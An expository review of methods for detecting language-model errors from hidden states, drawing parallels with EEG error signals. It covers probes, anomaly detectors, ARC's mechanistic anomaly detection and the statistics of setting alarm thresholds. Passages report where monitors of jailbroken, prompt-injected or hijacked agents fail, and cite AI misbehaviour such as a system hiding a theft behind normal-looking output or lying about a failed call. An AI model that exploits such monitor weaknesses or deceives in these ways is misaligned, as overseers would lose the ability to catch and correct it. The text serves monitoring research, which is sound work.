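Like the brain after a slip, a language model has more information for judging its answer once the answer is complete. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The hidden state at the line break is closer to the Pe than to the ERN, because it tracks the model's reported judgement, as the Pe tracks people's awareness of their errors.

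The two results involve different kinds of error, which weakens the comparison. Rabbitt's volunteers caught most of their errors, but they always knew which key was right and pressed the wrong one only because their hands slipped. Gemma's 32% comes from trivia questions, where many errors occur because the model lacks the relevant information. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia would also not notice the mistake after saying so.

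The model may also have no special access to its own errors. When Gemma judged wrong answers from GPT-4o, it accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. On the same questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. Gemma could evaluate another model's answers in much the same way as its own. It probably accepted its own wrong answers more often because its knowledge already favoured them.

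Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether models have special access to their own errors by training probes to predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states. The probes used hidden states computed from the question alone, before any answer. Across full test sets, another model's hidden states usually worked about as well as the model's own, partly because the three models tested tended to fail on the same questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states worked about 5% better for factual knowledge and no better for mathematics. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) likewise found that a model's own hidden states, taken before it answered questions about images, were no better than other models' hidden states for identifying its weaknesses.

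Both results concern hidden states before the answer, so they don't rule out special access at the line break. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that good performance alone can't establish such access. They examine two types of experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models learned to predict labels based on their own hidden states, but classifiers that had only the input text did equally well. In the other, models had to detect whether someone had tampered with their hidden states, but they couldn't reliably distinguish tampering from a change to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detected that something was unusual, without specific access to their internal states.

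A monitor needs only a signal that predicts errors, not special access. But if another model's hidden states predict those errors equally well, the signal lacks the independent information that a BCI user provides.

The closest parallel to the interaction ErrP comes from an experiment in which the experimenter changes the model's output. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an unrelated word into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model tended to answer no. If Lindsey had also added the corresponding concept to the model's earlier hidden states, it tended to answer yes. Here, as with a cursor that moves the wrong way, the output differs from a prior intention. An ordinary factual error involves no such mismatch, because the model produces the answer it was going to give.

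### Errors the signal must miss

Some errors resemble correct answers in the model's internal activity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago, and uses it just as it would use a correct one. When asked where an obscure person was born, the model has no such association and produces a plausible city.

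Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by stopping the model from using the person's name and measuring how much its prediction changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Detectors tested on LLaMA-3-8B found the other errors easily (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) but did much worse on associated errors (0.48 to 0.69). Some similarity between associated errors and correct answers is inevitable, because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the name in the same way. But the hidden states of the two groups also looked alike in tests that the sorting had not used.

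Associated errors limit the hit rate of any monitor that relies on these hidden states. Let $k$ be the share of errors that are associated, $s$ the hit rate on the others and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If associated errors look exactly like correct answers, they raise an alarm only as often as correct answers do, and the overall hit rate is

$$h = (1-k)s + kf$$

In LLaMA's answers, 16% of errors were associated. If a monitor caught 80% of the other errors but flagged associated errors only at its false-alarm rate of 5%, it would catch 68% of all errors. For the most popular subjects, about 29% of errors were associated, which would lower the hit rate to 58%. People probably ask more about well-known subjects, so a test set full of obscure ones could make a monitor look better than it would be in use.

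Even a perfect probe would miss some errors, because a hidden state depends only on the model's weights and the text so far. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive after the model's training ends. The same question produces the same answer and hidden states before and after the change, but the answer is right only before it. This is like Bollig's undetectable error, where the observer receives identical observations in both cases. A misunderstood request can cause the same problem, because two users may type the same words and want different things. The model can detect such errors only if the missing information enters its text, for example in an up-to-date document or a correction from the user.

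## Reading the signal with probes and anomaly detectors

An EEG decoder learns from a user's errors, which take time to collect. Labelled errors are much easier to get from a language model, because it can answer thousands of questions with known answers before anyone relies on it. The usual monitor for a language model is therefore a supervised probe, trained on answers marked right or wrong. The alternative is an anomaly detector, which uses no labelled errors and measures how far a hidden state lies from those the model produces in normal operation.

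### Training a probe

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, follow the standard procedure. They had Qwen3 models of three sizes answer general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA), with 6,473 to 10,000 training questions in each set. A simple rule marked the answers. On TriviaQA, for example, an answer was right if it contained the reference answer. Logistic regression then found the probe weights that made this loss as small as possible:

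$$L = -\sum_i \left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $p_i$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that it is wrong. A wrong answer adds 0.11 to the loss if $p_i$ is 0.9, but 2.30 if $p_i$ is 0.1. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can separate the training answers using chance patterns. Shrinkage protects EEG decoders from the same problem. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, found that without enough regularization, their probes' AUROC was 0.09 to 0.20 higher on the training data than on new data. When they first compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers, the gap fell to about 0.01.

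The amount of training data may also explain a conflict between two studies of RAGTruth, a collection of responses that language models wrote from supplied documents, with human annotations marking the passages the documents did not support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on 500 of these responses, and none did significantly better than chance (AUROC 0.43 to 0.57). Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth after training on 15,090 responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only about 400 for training after setting aside a fifth for testing, which is very few for one of their probes, which used 49,164 features. The studies also differed in other ways.

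### Choosing the layer and the token

The best layer for a probe is usually between the middle and the end of the network. For Mrykhin and Malykh's probes on completed answers, the median best layer was 25 of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 57 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The final layers are less useful because they mostly prepare the next token.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, also found that intermediate layers worked best, but the exact layer varied widely between models and data sets. A developer can find it by training a probe on every layer and comparing the probes on held-out answers, but this is slow. Wang and colleagues propose a faster method, which needs no labels, that estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary in at each layer and chooses the first layer where this number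 reaches a lasting peak.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, use all the layers instead of choosing among them. For each layer, they measure how closely the change in the hidden state follows the model's attention to earlier tokens, and train a small network on these measurements. The network's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.84 across three models and four data sets, compared with 0.53 to 0.78 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model.

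The choice of token also matters. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the tokens containing the answer, but Wang and colleagues point out that finding those tokens in free text requires either the correct answer or a second language model. Many probes use the last token instead. This works less well when the model repeats itself or drifts off the subject after answering, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the end of the first sentence consistently worked better. In a long response, an unsupported claim could be anywhere, so Rathmayr and colleagues average the hidden states over the whole response.

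### Before, during and after the answer

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict whether a model's code will be correct before the model writes any of it, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The signal remained after the researchers removed everything that prompt length could explain, so the probe was not just using length as a measure of difficulty.

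A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. If a model samples ten answers to the same question and six are right, all ten share that hidden state, so the probe gives them the same score. Telling the right answers from the wrong ones requires a reading during or after the answer.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, compared probe readings at the end of the prompt and the end of the answer in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.95 at the end of the prompt and 0.92 to 0.99 at the end of the answer. The later reading was better in all six comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. Most of the information these probes used was therefore available before the answer began, which suggests they relied heavily on how hard the question was for the model.

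Mrykhin and Malykh inserted a few trained vectors into the prompt, which changed the model's processing in a way that made errors easier to detect. With these vectors, a probe applied before the answer beat an ordinary probe applied after it in eight of nine combinations of model and data set. When both probes were applied after the answer, the vectors raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.11 in eight of the nine combinations. But the vectors change every hidden state that follows them, so the monitor has to process the text separately to keep the answer unchanged.

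Probes can also be applied while a model is still writing out its reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this on a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. A probe used the hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. It reached an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 responses that a filter had identified as not yet stating an answer. The figure is rough because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, and 15 of the responses had already stated an answer in a format the filter missed.

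An early warning of this kind does not mean that the model has already chosen its answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a probe for predicting a model's answer from its hidden state. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, and scored 0.857 one token before. By then the hidden state has to contain the information needed to write the next word, so the probe may be detecting that word rather than an earlier decision. This result is compatible with an early warning, because signs that a question is hard for the model can appear long before a probe can read a particular answer.

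### Measuring distance from normal

Labelled errors only cover the kinds of failure that developers have already collected. An anomaly detector might also catch new kinds, because it learns only from normal operation. The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the new hidden state, and $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of hidden states from normal operation. The formula uses the covariance matrix as LDA does for EEG, but compares the new state with only one group.

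Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. In normal operation both average 0 and have a variance of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, at 2.83. Their Mahalanobis distances are

$$\sqrt{\frac{4+4-1.6\times 4}{0.36}} = 2.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{4+4+1.6\times 4}{0.36}} = 6.3$$

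The second point is three times as far away, because the two numbers rarely have opposite signs in normal operation.

A real hidden state with 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than a modest sample can estimate well. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler score, which divides each number's deviation by its usual spread and ignores the covariances. The detector applies this score to the change in the hidden state from each layer to the next, combines the layers' scores, and makes the model abstain if the total passes a threshold. Without the covariances, though, the score would give both points in the example above a distance of 2.83 and miss the odd combination.

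### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Looking for odd hidden states is a rough version of a more ambitious idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory. In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed checking whether a model produced its output for the normal reason. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model holds internally but leaves out of its output.

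In the proposal's example, a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and an AI system predicts what the cameras will show. In the training examples, the system predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. Later it predicts the same picture when a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. The output looks normal, and nobody has labelled examples of this trick. ARC wants to find an explanation of how the system's computation normally leads to the picture, then check whether that explanation also covers the new case.

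In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation and thought finding explanations for real models might be impossible. It is still working on the problem, and in *Returning to ARC* its executive director describes this work as the core of its research agenda.

Other researchers have tested simpler methods using a test introduced in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They train a model to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. They then train a detector only on Alice's easy questions and check whether it can distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

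*mad research update*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, reports that a simple anomaly detector initially achieved a high average AUROC of 0.95. But each way of answering had only one name, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the prompt did not mention Alice.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this harder by using 16 names for each role and testing with names the detector had not seen. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was then 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over all the detectors they tried, the AUROC for Llama was 0.89 to 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic, but only 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on judging whether a text was positive or negative, although Llama had learned the faulty rule for both. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* links the weaker results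 to the average hidden states for the two ways of answering, which were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

EleutherAI also tried methods closer to ARC's idea, which estimate how much each part of the model contributed to the answer. According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of them consistently beat detectors that used hidden states alone. Scoring a whole batch of questions together worked better. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, one such method averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Batch scoring would suit a review of past records better than a monitor that has to judge each answer as it appears.

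### Unusual but right, ordinary but wrong

These tests measured whether the detectors could tell that the model had used the faulty rule, rather than whether its answer was wrong, and the faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. The Mahalanobis detector for Mistral scored 0.83 on questions where the rule gave the right answer and 0.79 on questions where it gave a wrong one. Recognising the rule in both cases is a success for ARC's purposes, but in an error monitor every alarm on a right answer would be a false alarm.

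A right answer can also look unusual because the request is rare or in an unfamiliar form. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, included harmless conversations translated into Swahili in their benchmark to measure such false alarms. EEG has a similar problem, since a rare event evokes a response whether or not it is an error.

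Even text length can mislead a detector. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested a score that appeared to separate spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919. Among messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530.

Wrong answers can have ordinary hidden states. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on all 12 combinations of four data sets and three models. The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of them. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that this is because the model generates wrong answers in the same way as right ones, so their hidden states need not be unusual. The errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to strong but false associations are an example.

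A distance score can even rank cases backwards. Saghir described each text by nine features of how its hidden states changed from layer to layer. On hate speech, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 with these features, but the distance from normal texts reached only 0.444, which is worse than guessing. The average squared distance of a group has two parts:

$$\text{average } D^2 = \text{squared distance of the group's centre} + \text{spread around that centre}$$

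Suppose normal texts have a spread of 9 around their centre, while hateful texts have a spread of 5 around a centre whose squared distance from the normal one is 2. The average squared distance from the normal centre is then 9 for normal texts and 7 (2 + 5) for hateful ones, so the detector tends to rank the normal texts as more suspicious. A supervised probe avoids this because its labels show which direction indicates trouble. Saghir studied kinds of text rather than wrong answers, but a cluster of similar mistakes could cause the same reversal.

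Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*. They estimated how probable each hidden state was under a model of normal ones, and detected hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.99. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give a reason to compare such figures with scores from the text alone. On HaluEval, a popular test set that pairs each question with a right and a wrong answer, a simple comparison of the answers' wording scored 0.98 without a language model. On HaluBench, where models had written their answers freely, every detector that used no labels was near chance, while the best supervised probes reached 0.91. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not use the data sets on which Nielsen and colleagues did best, so the disagreement is unresolved.

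Anomaly scores may be more useful as an addition to a trained classifier. Feng and colleagues trained a safety classifier and tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data, such as lying about a failed software call. While raising few false alarms on familiar, safe conversations, it caught 39% of the cases. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%, a larger gain than from using a classifier 20 times the size. An error monitor could use an anomaly score in the same way, to find failures that nobody has labelled yet.

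### Disagreement among sampled answers

A monitor can also look for errors in the output by asking the model the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. Software sorts them into groups that mean the same thing and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the answers in group $c$. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, so $H$ is 0.80. If all ten mean Canberra, $H$ is 0, even if each has a different wording. If all ten mean different things, $H$ is 2.30.

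Semantic entropy requires no labelled errors and no access to hidden states, but Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much compute as generating a single answer. It also misses consistent mistakes, because if all ten answers are Sydney, the entropy is 0. The entropy can also be high without any error when a prompt has many good answers, such as a request for a book recommendation.

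A semantic entropy probe reduces computation by predicting the entropy from one hidden state. It requires repeated sampling only during training. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.78. A version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which learns directly from labels of right and wrong, did better in 9 of 12 combinations of model and data set.

Agnimo and colleagues found no score of this general kind that worked everywhere. Most of their scores were useful on short factual questions. On RAGTruth, the scores were much closer to chance, and for one model the best predictor of an unsupported claim was the length of the response.

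### What hidden states add to the output

Most probe studies report how well hidden states alone predict errors. A developer who already has the text, the token probabilities and perhaps several sampled answers needs to know how much the hidden states add. Li, Ma and Wang measured this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026).

They used two tasks about computer security. In the open recall task, the model received a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its official identifier. The answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task was a set of multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues divided the information available without hidden states into five blocks:

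- the identifier or option letter that the model gave
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the response or the chosen option
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers, plus the model's stated confidence on the recall task
- the prompt

They trained a simple classifier on each block and another to combine the five scores. Then they added the score from a hidden-state probe and measured the change in AUROC:

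| Model and task | Output information | Hidden state | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, with its full response | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

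Li and colleagues summarise the gains from adding hidden states to the output information as about 0.004 for open recall and 0.039 for multiple choice. Hidden states alone did better on open recall than on multiple choice, but they added much less on that task because the output information was already close to perfect. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains are more similar, at about 14% for open recall and 16% to 24% for multiple choice.

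The open recall baseline had an unusual advantage because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.983. Having learned which identifiers are fake would not help with a newly invented one, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how well the method would work in that case.

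The last two rows show how much the gain depends on the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, and including the explanation cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. When the token probabilities and repeated answers were removed, hidden states added more, but the combined detector was worse. Hidden states therefore overlap with evidence that a monitor could also get by sampling. Because a large gain may only mean that the researchers compared the probe with a weak baseline, the early reading at 48 tokens should be treated with caution. In one version of that test, the hidden states scored 0.777 against 0.523 for surface features of the text, which are a much easier baseline to beat than Li and colleagues' five blocks.

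### The information ceiling

There is a limit to what hidden states can add, because the text and the model's fixed weights completely determine them. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, let $x$ be the full text of the question and answer, and let $h(x)$ be the hidden states that the model computes from it. The best possible predictions then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x])^2\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h(x)])^2\right]$$

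The left side is the average squared error of the best predictor using the text, and the right side is the same error for the best predictor using the hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) proves a version of this for the steps of a reasoning process.

A probe predicts errors less accurately if the hidden states lose a distinction that affects how likely an answer is to be wrong. Suppose two equally common kinds of answer are wrong 10% and 50% of the time. A predictor that can tell them apart has an average squared error of (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. If both kinds produce the same hidden state, a probe can do no better than predict 30% for both, which raises the average squared error to 0.21.

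Hidden states can still help in practice, because no real classifier is the best possible one. The text "17 × 23 = 381" contains everything needed to see that the answer is wrong, but a classifier that counts words and characters can't multiply. A language model might compute 391 in its layers, and the mismatch could then show up in a hidden state, where a probe can find it with a weighted sum instead of doing the multiplication itself. Li and colleagues' text classifiers used counts of words and short strings of letters, so the probe's gain over them is consistent with the limit.

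Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes on a model's hidden states detected unsupported content much better than the model did when asked directly. They gave four models source documents, a question and a response, and asked whether any part of the response lacked support. The models' probability of answering "yes" had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73, while probes on the same models' hidden states reached 0.88 to 0.89. Part of the difference comes from training, because the probes had learned from thousands of labelled responses what RAGTruth's annotators counted as unsupported, and the prompted models had not.

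### New data sets and languages

A monitor in use will receive questions unlike those in its training data, a problem Orgad and colleagues warned about in 2024. According to Singh, they found that probes transferred poorly between data sets that required different skills.

Mrykhin and Malykh's results show that the problem remains. They trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three data sets and tested them on the third:

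| Data set left out of training | Ordinary probe | Probe with trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

These scores are close to chance. The data sets differ in the form of the answers and the kind of mistake, since a slip in a calculation has little in common with a forgotten fact. Kumaran and colleagues' verdict probes also transferred well from sentence comparisons to trivia but badly in the other direction, so good transfer in one direction is weak evidence of good transfer in the other.

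Probe scores seem to fall less when the language changes. Singh tested probes on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India type. Singh made the test text by taking Hindi questions about short passages and replacing some of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones from a dictionary. Probes trained on Hindi or English alone scored 0.88 to 0.99 on the mixed text. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they scored less than 0.05 below a probe trained on Hinglish. Hindi-trained probes always did better than English-trained ones, perhaps because the mixed text keeps Hindi's script and grammar.

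The highest figures are the least certain. Mistral answered fewer than 1% of the Hinglish questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.991 depends on at most about 20 right answers. Llama got 24% right, which makes its scores of 0.90 to 0.96 more reliable. The marking rule could also have raised the probes' scores. It compared the words of each answer with the reference answer, so it might have counted a correct answer in the wrong language as an error, and a probe could then score well by learning to detect the language. Natural Hinglish may also be harder than text made with a dictionary.

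The models in Singh's study always had to find an answer in a passage, whereas Mrykhin and Malykh changed the task. Together, the results suggest that a probe generalizes more easily to new wording than to new kinds of error. A developer who wants to monitor several tasks should therefore collect labelled answers from each.

### Reading another model's text

A probe on one model can also check text written by another. In Rathmayr and colleagues' design, a model they call the observer processes the source documents, the question and the finished response without generating anything, and the probe reads the observer's hidden states. This allows checks on commercial models whose internals are unavailable.

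One probe worked across responses from six models, and leaving the model under test out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. The observer's size made little difference, with an AUROC of 0.879 at 3 billion parameters and 0.894 at 14 billion. Averaging the larger observer's score with that of a separate classifier that marks unsupported passages raised the AUROC to 0.924.

The observer's task is easier than judging an answer from memory, because it has the source documents. Mrykhin and Malykh tested the harder case with TriviaQA, where the detector has to rely on its own knowledge. Each probe generally did best on answers from the model it was trained on. But for most models, the best detector of their errors was a probe on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, rather than one on the model that wrote the answer. A developer with a small model may therefore detect more of the small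 model's errors by having a larger model read its answers. This takes extra computation, because the detector can no longer reuse hidden states that the small model has already computed.

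## Turning a score into an alarm

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks errors above correct cases. To use the probe as a monitor, an operator must also choose one threshold for raising an alarm, and can usually tolerate few false alarms. A probe with a high AUROC may catch very few errors at a threshold that strict.

Suppose every error scores higher than 94% of the correct cases and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that catches an error also raises a false alarm on 6% of the correct cases. An operator who can accept false alarms on only 5% of the correct cases therefore can't catch any errors.

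*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in detectors that use a model's internals to recognise attempts to get around its safety training. For one kind of attempt, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 11% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Averaged over twelve kinds, the best AUROC was 0.96, yet no internal detector caught more than 42% at thresholds meant to give 1% false alarms.

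A detector with a lower AUROC can produce a smaller share of false alarms. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compares a simple filter for detecting violations with monitors based on two frontier models, Astra and Gemini. The monitors had a higher AUROC (0.96 against 0.90), but at the thresholds used, 98% of the filter's alarms were real, compared with 72% for Astra and 74% for Gemini.

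### When errors are rare

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on how common errors are as well as on the monitor. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and its monitor has a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over 10,000 actions, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Right actions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
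| Total | 567 | 9,433 | 10,000 |

Only 72 of the 567 alarms are real, or about 13%. If π is the share of cases that are errors, $s$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

Ferrez and Millán's cursor monitor had a much higher false-alarm rate, 15%, but about 71% of its alarms were real because a third of the cursor's steps were wrong. If only 1% of the steps had been wrong, about 5% of its alarms would have been real. For half of the agent monitor's alarms to be real at the same hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. A threshold strict enough for that would usually catch fewer errors.

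Published tests rarely show this problem, because they contain far more errors than a system would meet in use. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over or that behave abnormally. In the test sets that mixed such cases with normal ones, they made up 16% to 86% of the total. The researchers then tested their own detectors, which read the record of an agent's actions rather than its hidden states. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

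Whether 13% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm makes the model rethink a step, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates that at least 56% to 59% of alarms must be real for Llama-3.1-8B to gain accuracy overall. For another model, the minimum is below 30%. For robots that stop and start over after an alarm, *RESCUE* (2026) puts the break-even false-alarm rate at about 1% or lower, but monitors set for 5% reached about 7%.

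### Many chances for a false alarm

An agent may take many steps to finish one task, and the monitor can raise a false alarm at each of them. If each step has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ correct steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of steps, the chance that a faultless ten-step task finishes without an alarm is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the monitor interrupts 40% of these tasks. It interrupts 64% of faultless twenty-step tasks.

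Steps in the same task are usually related, so the true figure may differ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) puts the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps between 5%, if false alarms always occur together, and 50%, if they never do. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per step alone how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

The remedy is to measure false alarms over the whole task or response. The operator takes the highest score from each error-free task and sets the threshold so that only 5% of these scores exceed it. If a task has ten independent steps, this allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* to a monitor that checks every token, counting a response as a false alarm if any token's score crosses the threshold.

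Long inputs can also cause false alarms. Two of the probe designs that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini raised false alarms on 1% to 2% of short, ordinary prompts, but on 44% and 82% of prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. Both designs use the highest-scoring tokens in a prompt, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain tokens with high scores. That may explain only part of the rise, since some other designs that use maximum scores stayed below 2%.

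### Certifying a threshold

An operator has to estimate a monitor's false-alarm rate from a sample of error-free cases. One cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score in that sample, so that the monitor raises an alarm only on scores above it.

Even this threshold may be too low if the sample happens to contain no high scores. Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and consider the score that exactly a share α of all error-free cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every case in the sample falls below that score. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so for $m$ independent cases the probability is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ, the operator needs

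$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05. The right side is then −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 error-free cases. At the same confidence, the operator needs 29 cases for a 10% false-alarm rate and 299 for a 1% rate.

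A larger sample allows a lower threshold. Gao could certify a 5% rate with the threshold at the second-highest score in a sample of 100 cases, or at the twelfth-highest in a sample of 372. Cutting off the top 5% of the 372 scores would have put the threshold at about the nineteenth-highest, but that leaves no allowance for an unrepresentative sample.

Fifty-nine cases are easy to collect for a question-answering model but harder for an agent whose tasks each take many steps. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. Because the sample contains no errors, it can't be used to estimate the hit rate.

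### Four monitors at fixed budgets

Gao set thresholds in this way for monitors on four tasks, with false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% and 95% confidence, and then measured the results on separate test data. The table shows the monitors that combined hidden states with information from the visible text:

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | 5% budget: hit rate / false alarms | 10% budget: hit rate / false alarms |
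|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will carry out instructions that an attacker planted | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20% |
| Whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the high-stakes task, the monitor missed more than a third of the cases at the 5% budget despite its AUROC of 0.957. Scarce calibration data may explain some of the misses. With only 69 negative cases, Gao had to use the highest score among them as the threshold, and the monitor then raised far fewer false alarms than the budget allowed. The refusal task had 372 negative cases, but even a threshold without the safety margin caught only about 75% of refusals at the 5% budget. More data would not have helped much there, because too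 many refusals scored no higher than ordinary requests.

The third task used AgentDojo, a test in which text returned by an agent's tools contains an attacker's instructions. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. Gao's probe read the hidden states just after the planted text, before the agent's next action. A version that averaged the hidden states over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

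These two results use different units. The AUROC compares single attempts, but the threshold was stricter because it had to keep false alarms low across all the safe attempts in a case. When Gao used only one attempt per case, the combined monitor's hit rate at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt was used.

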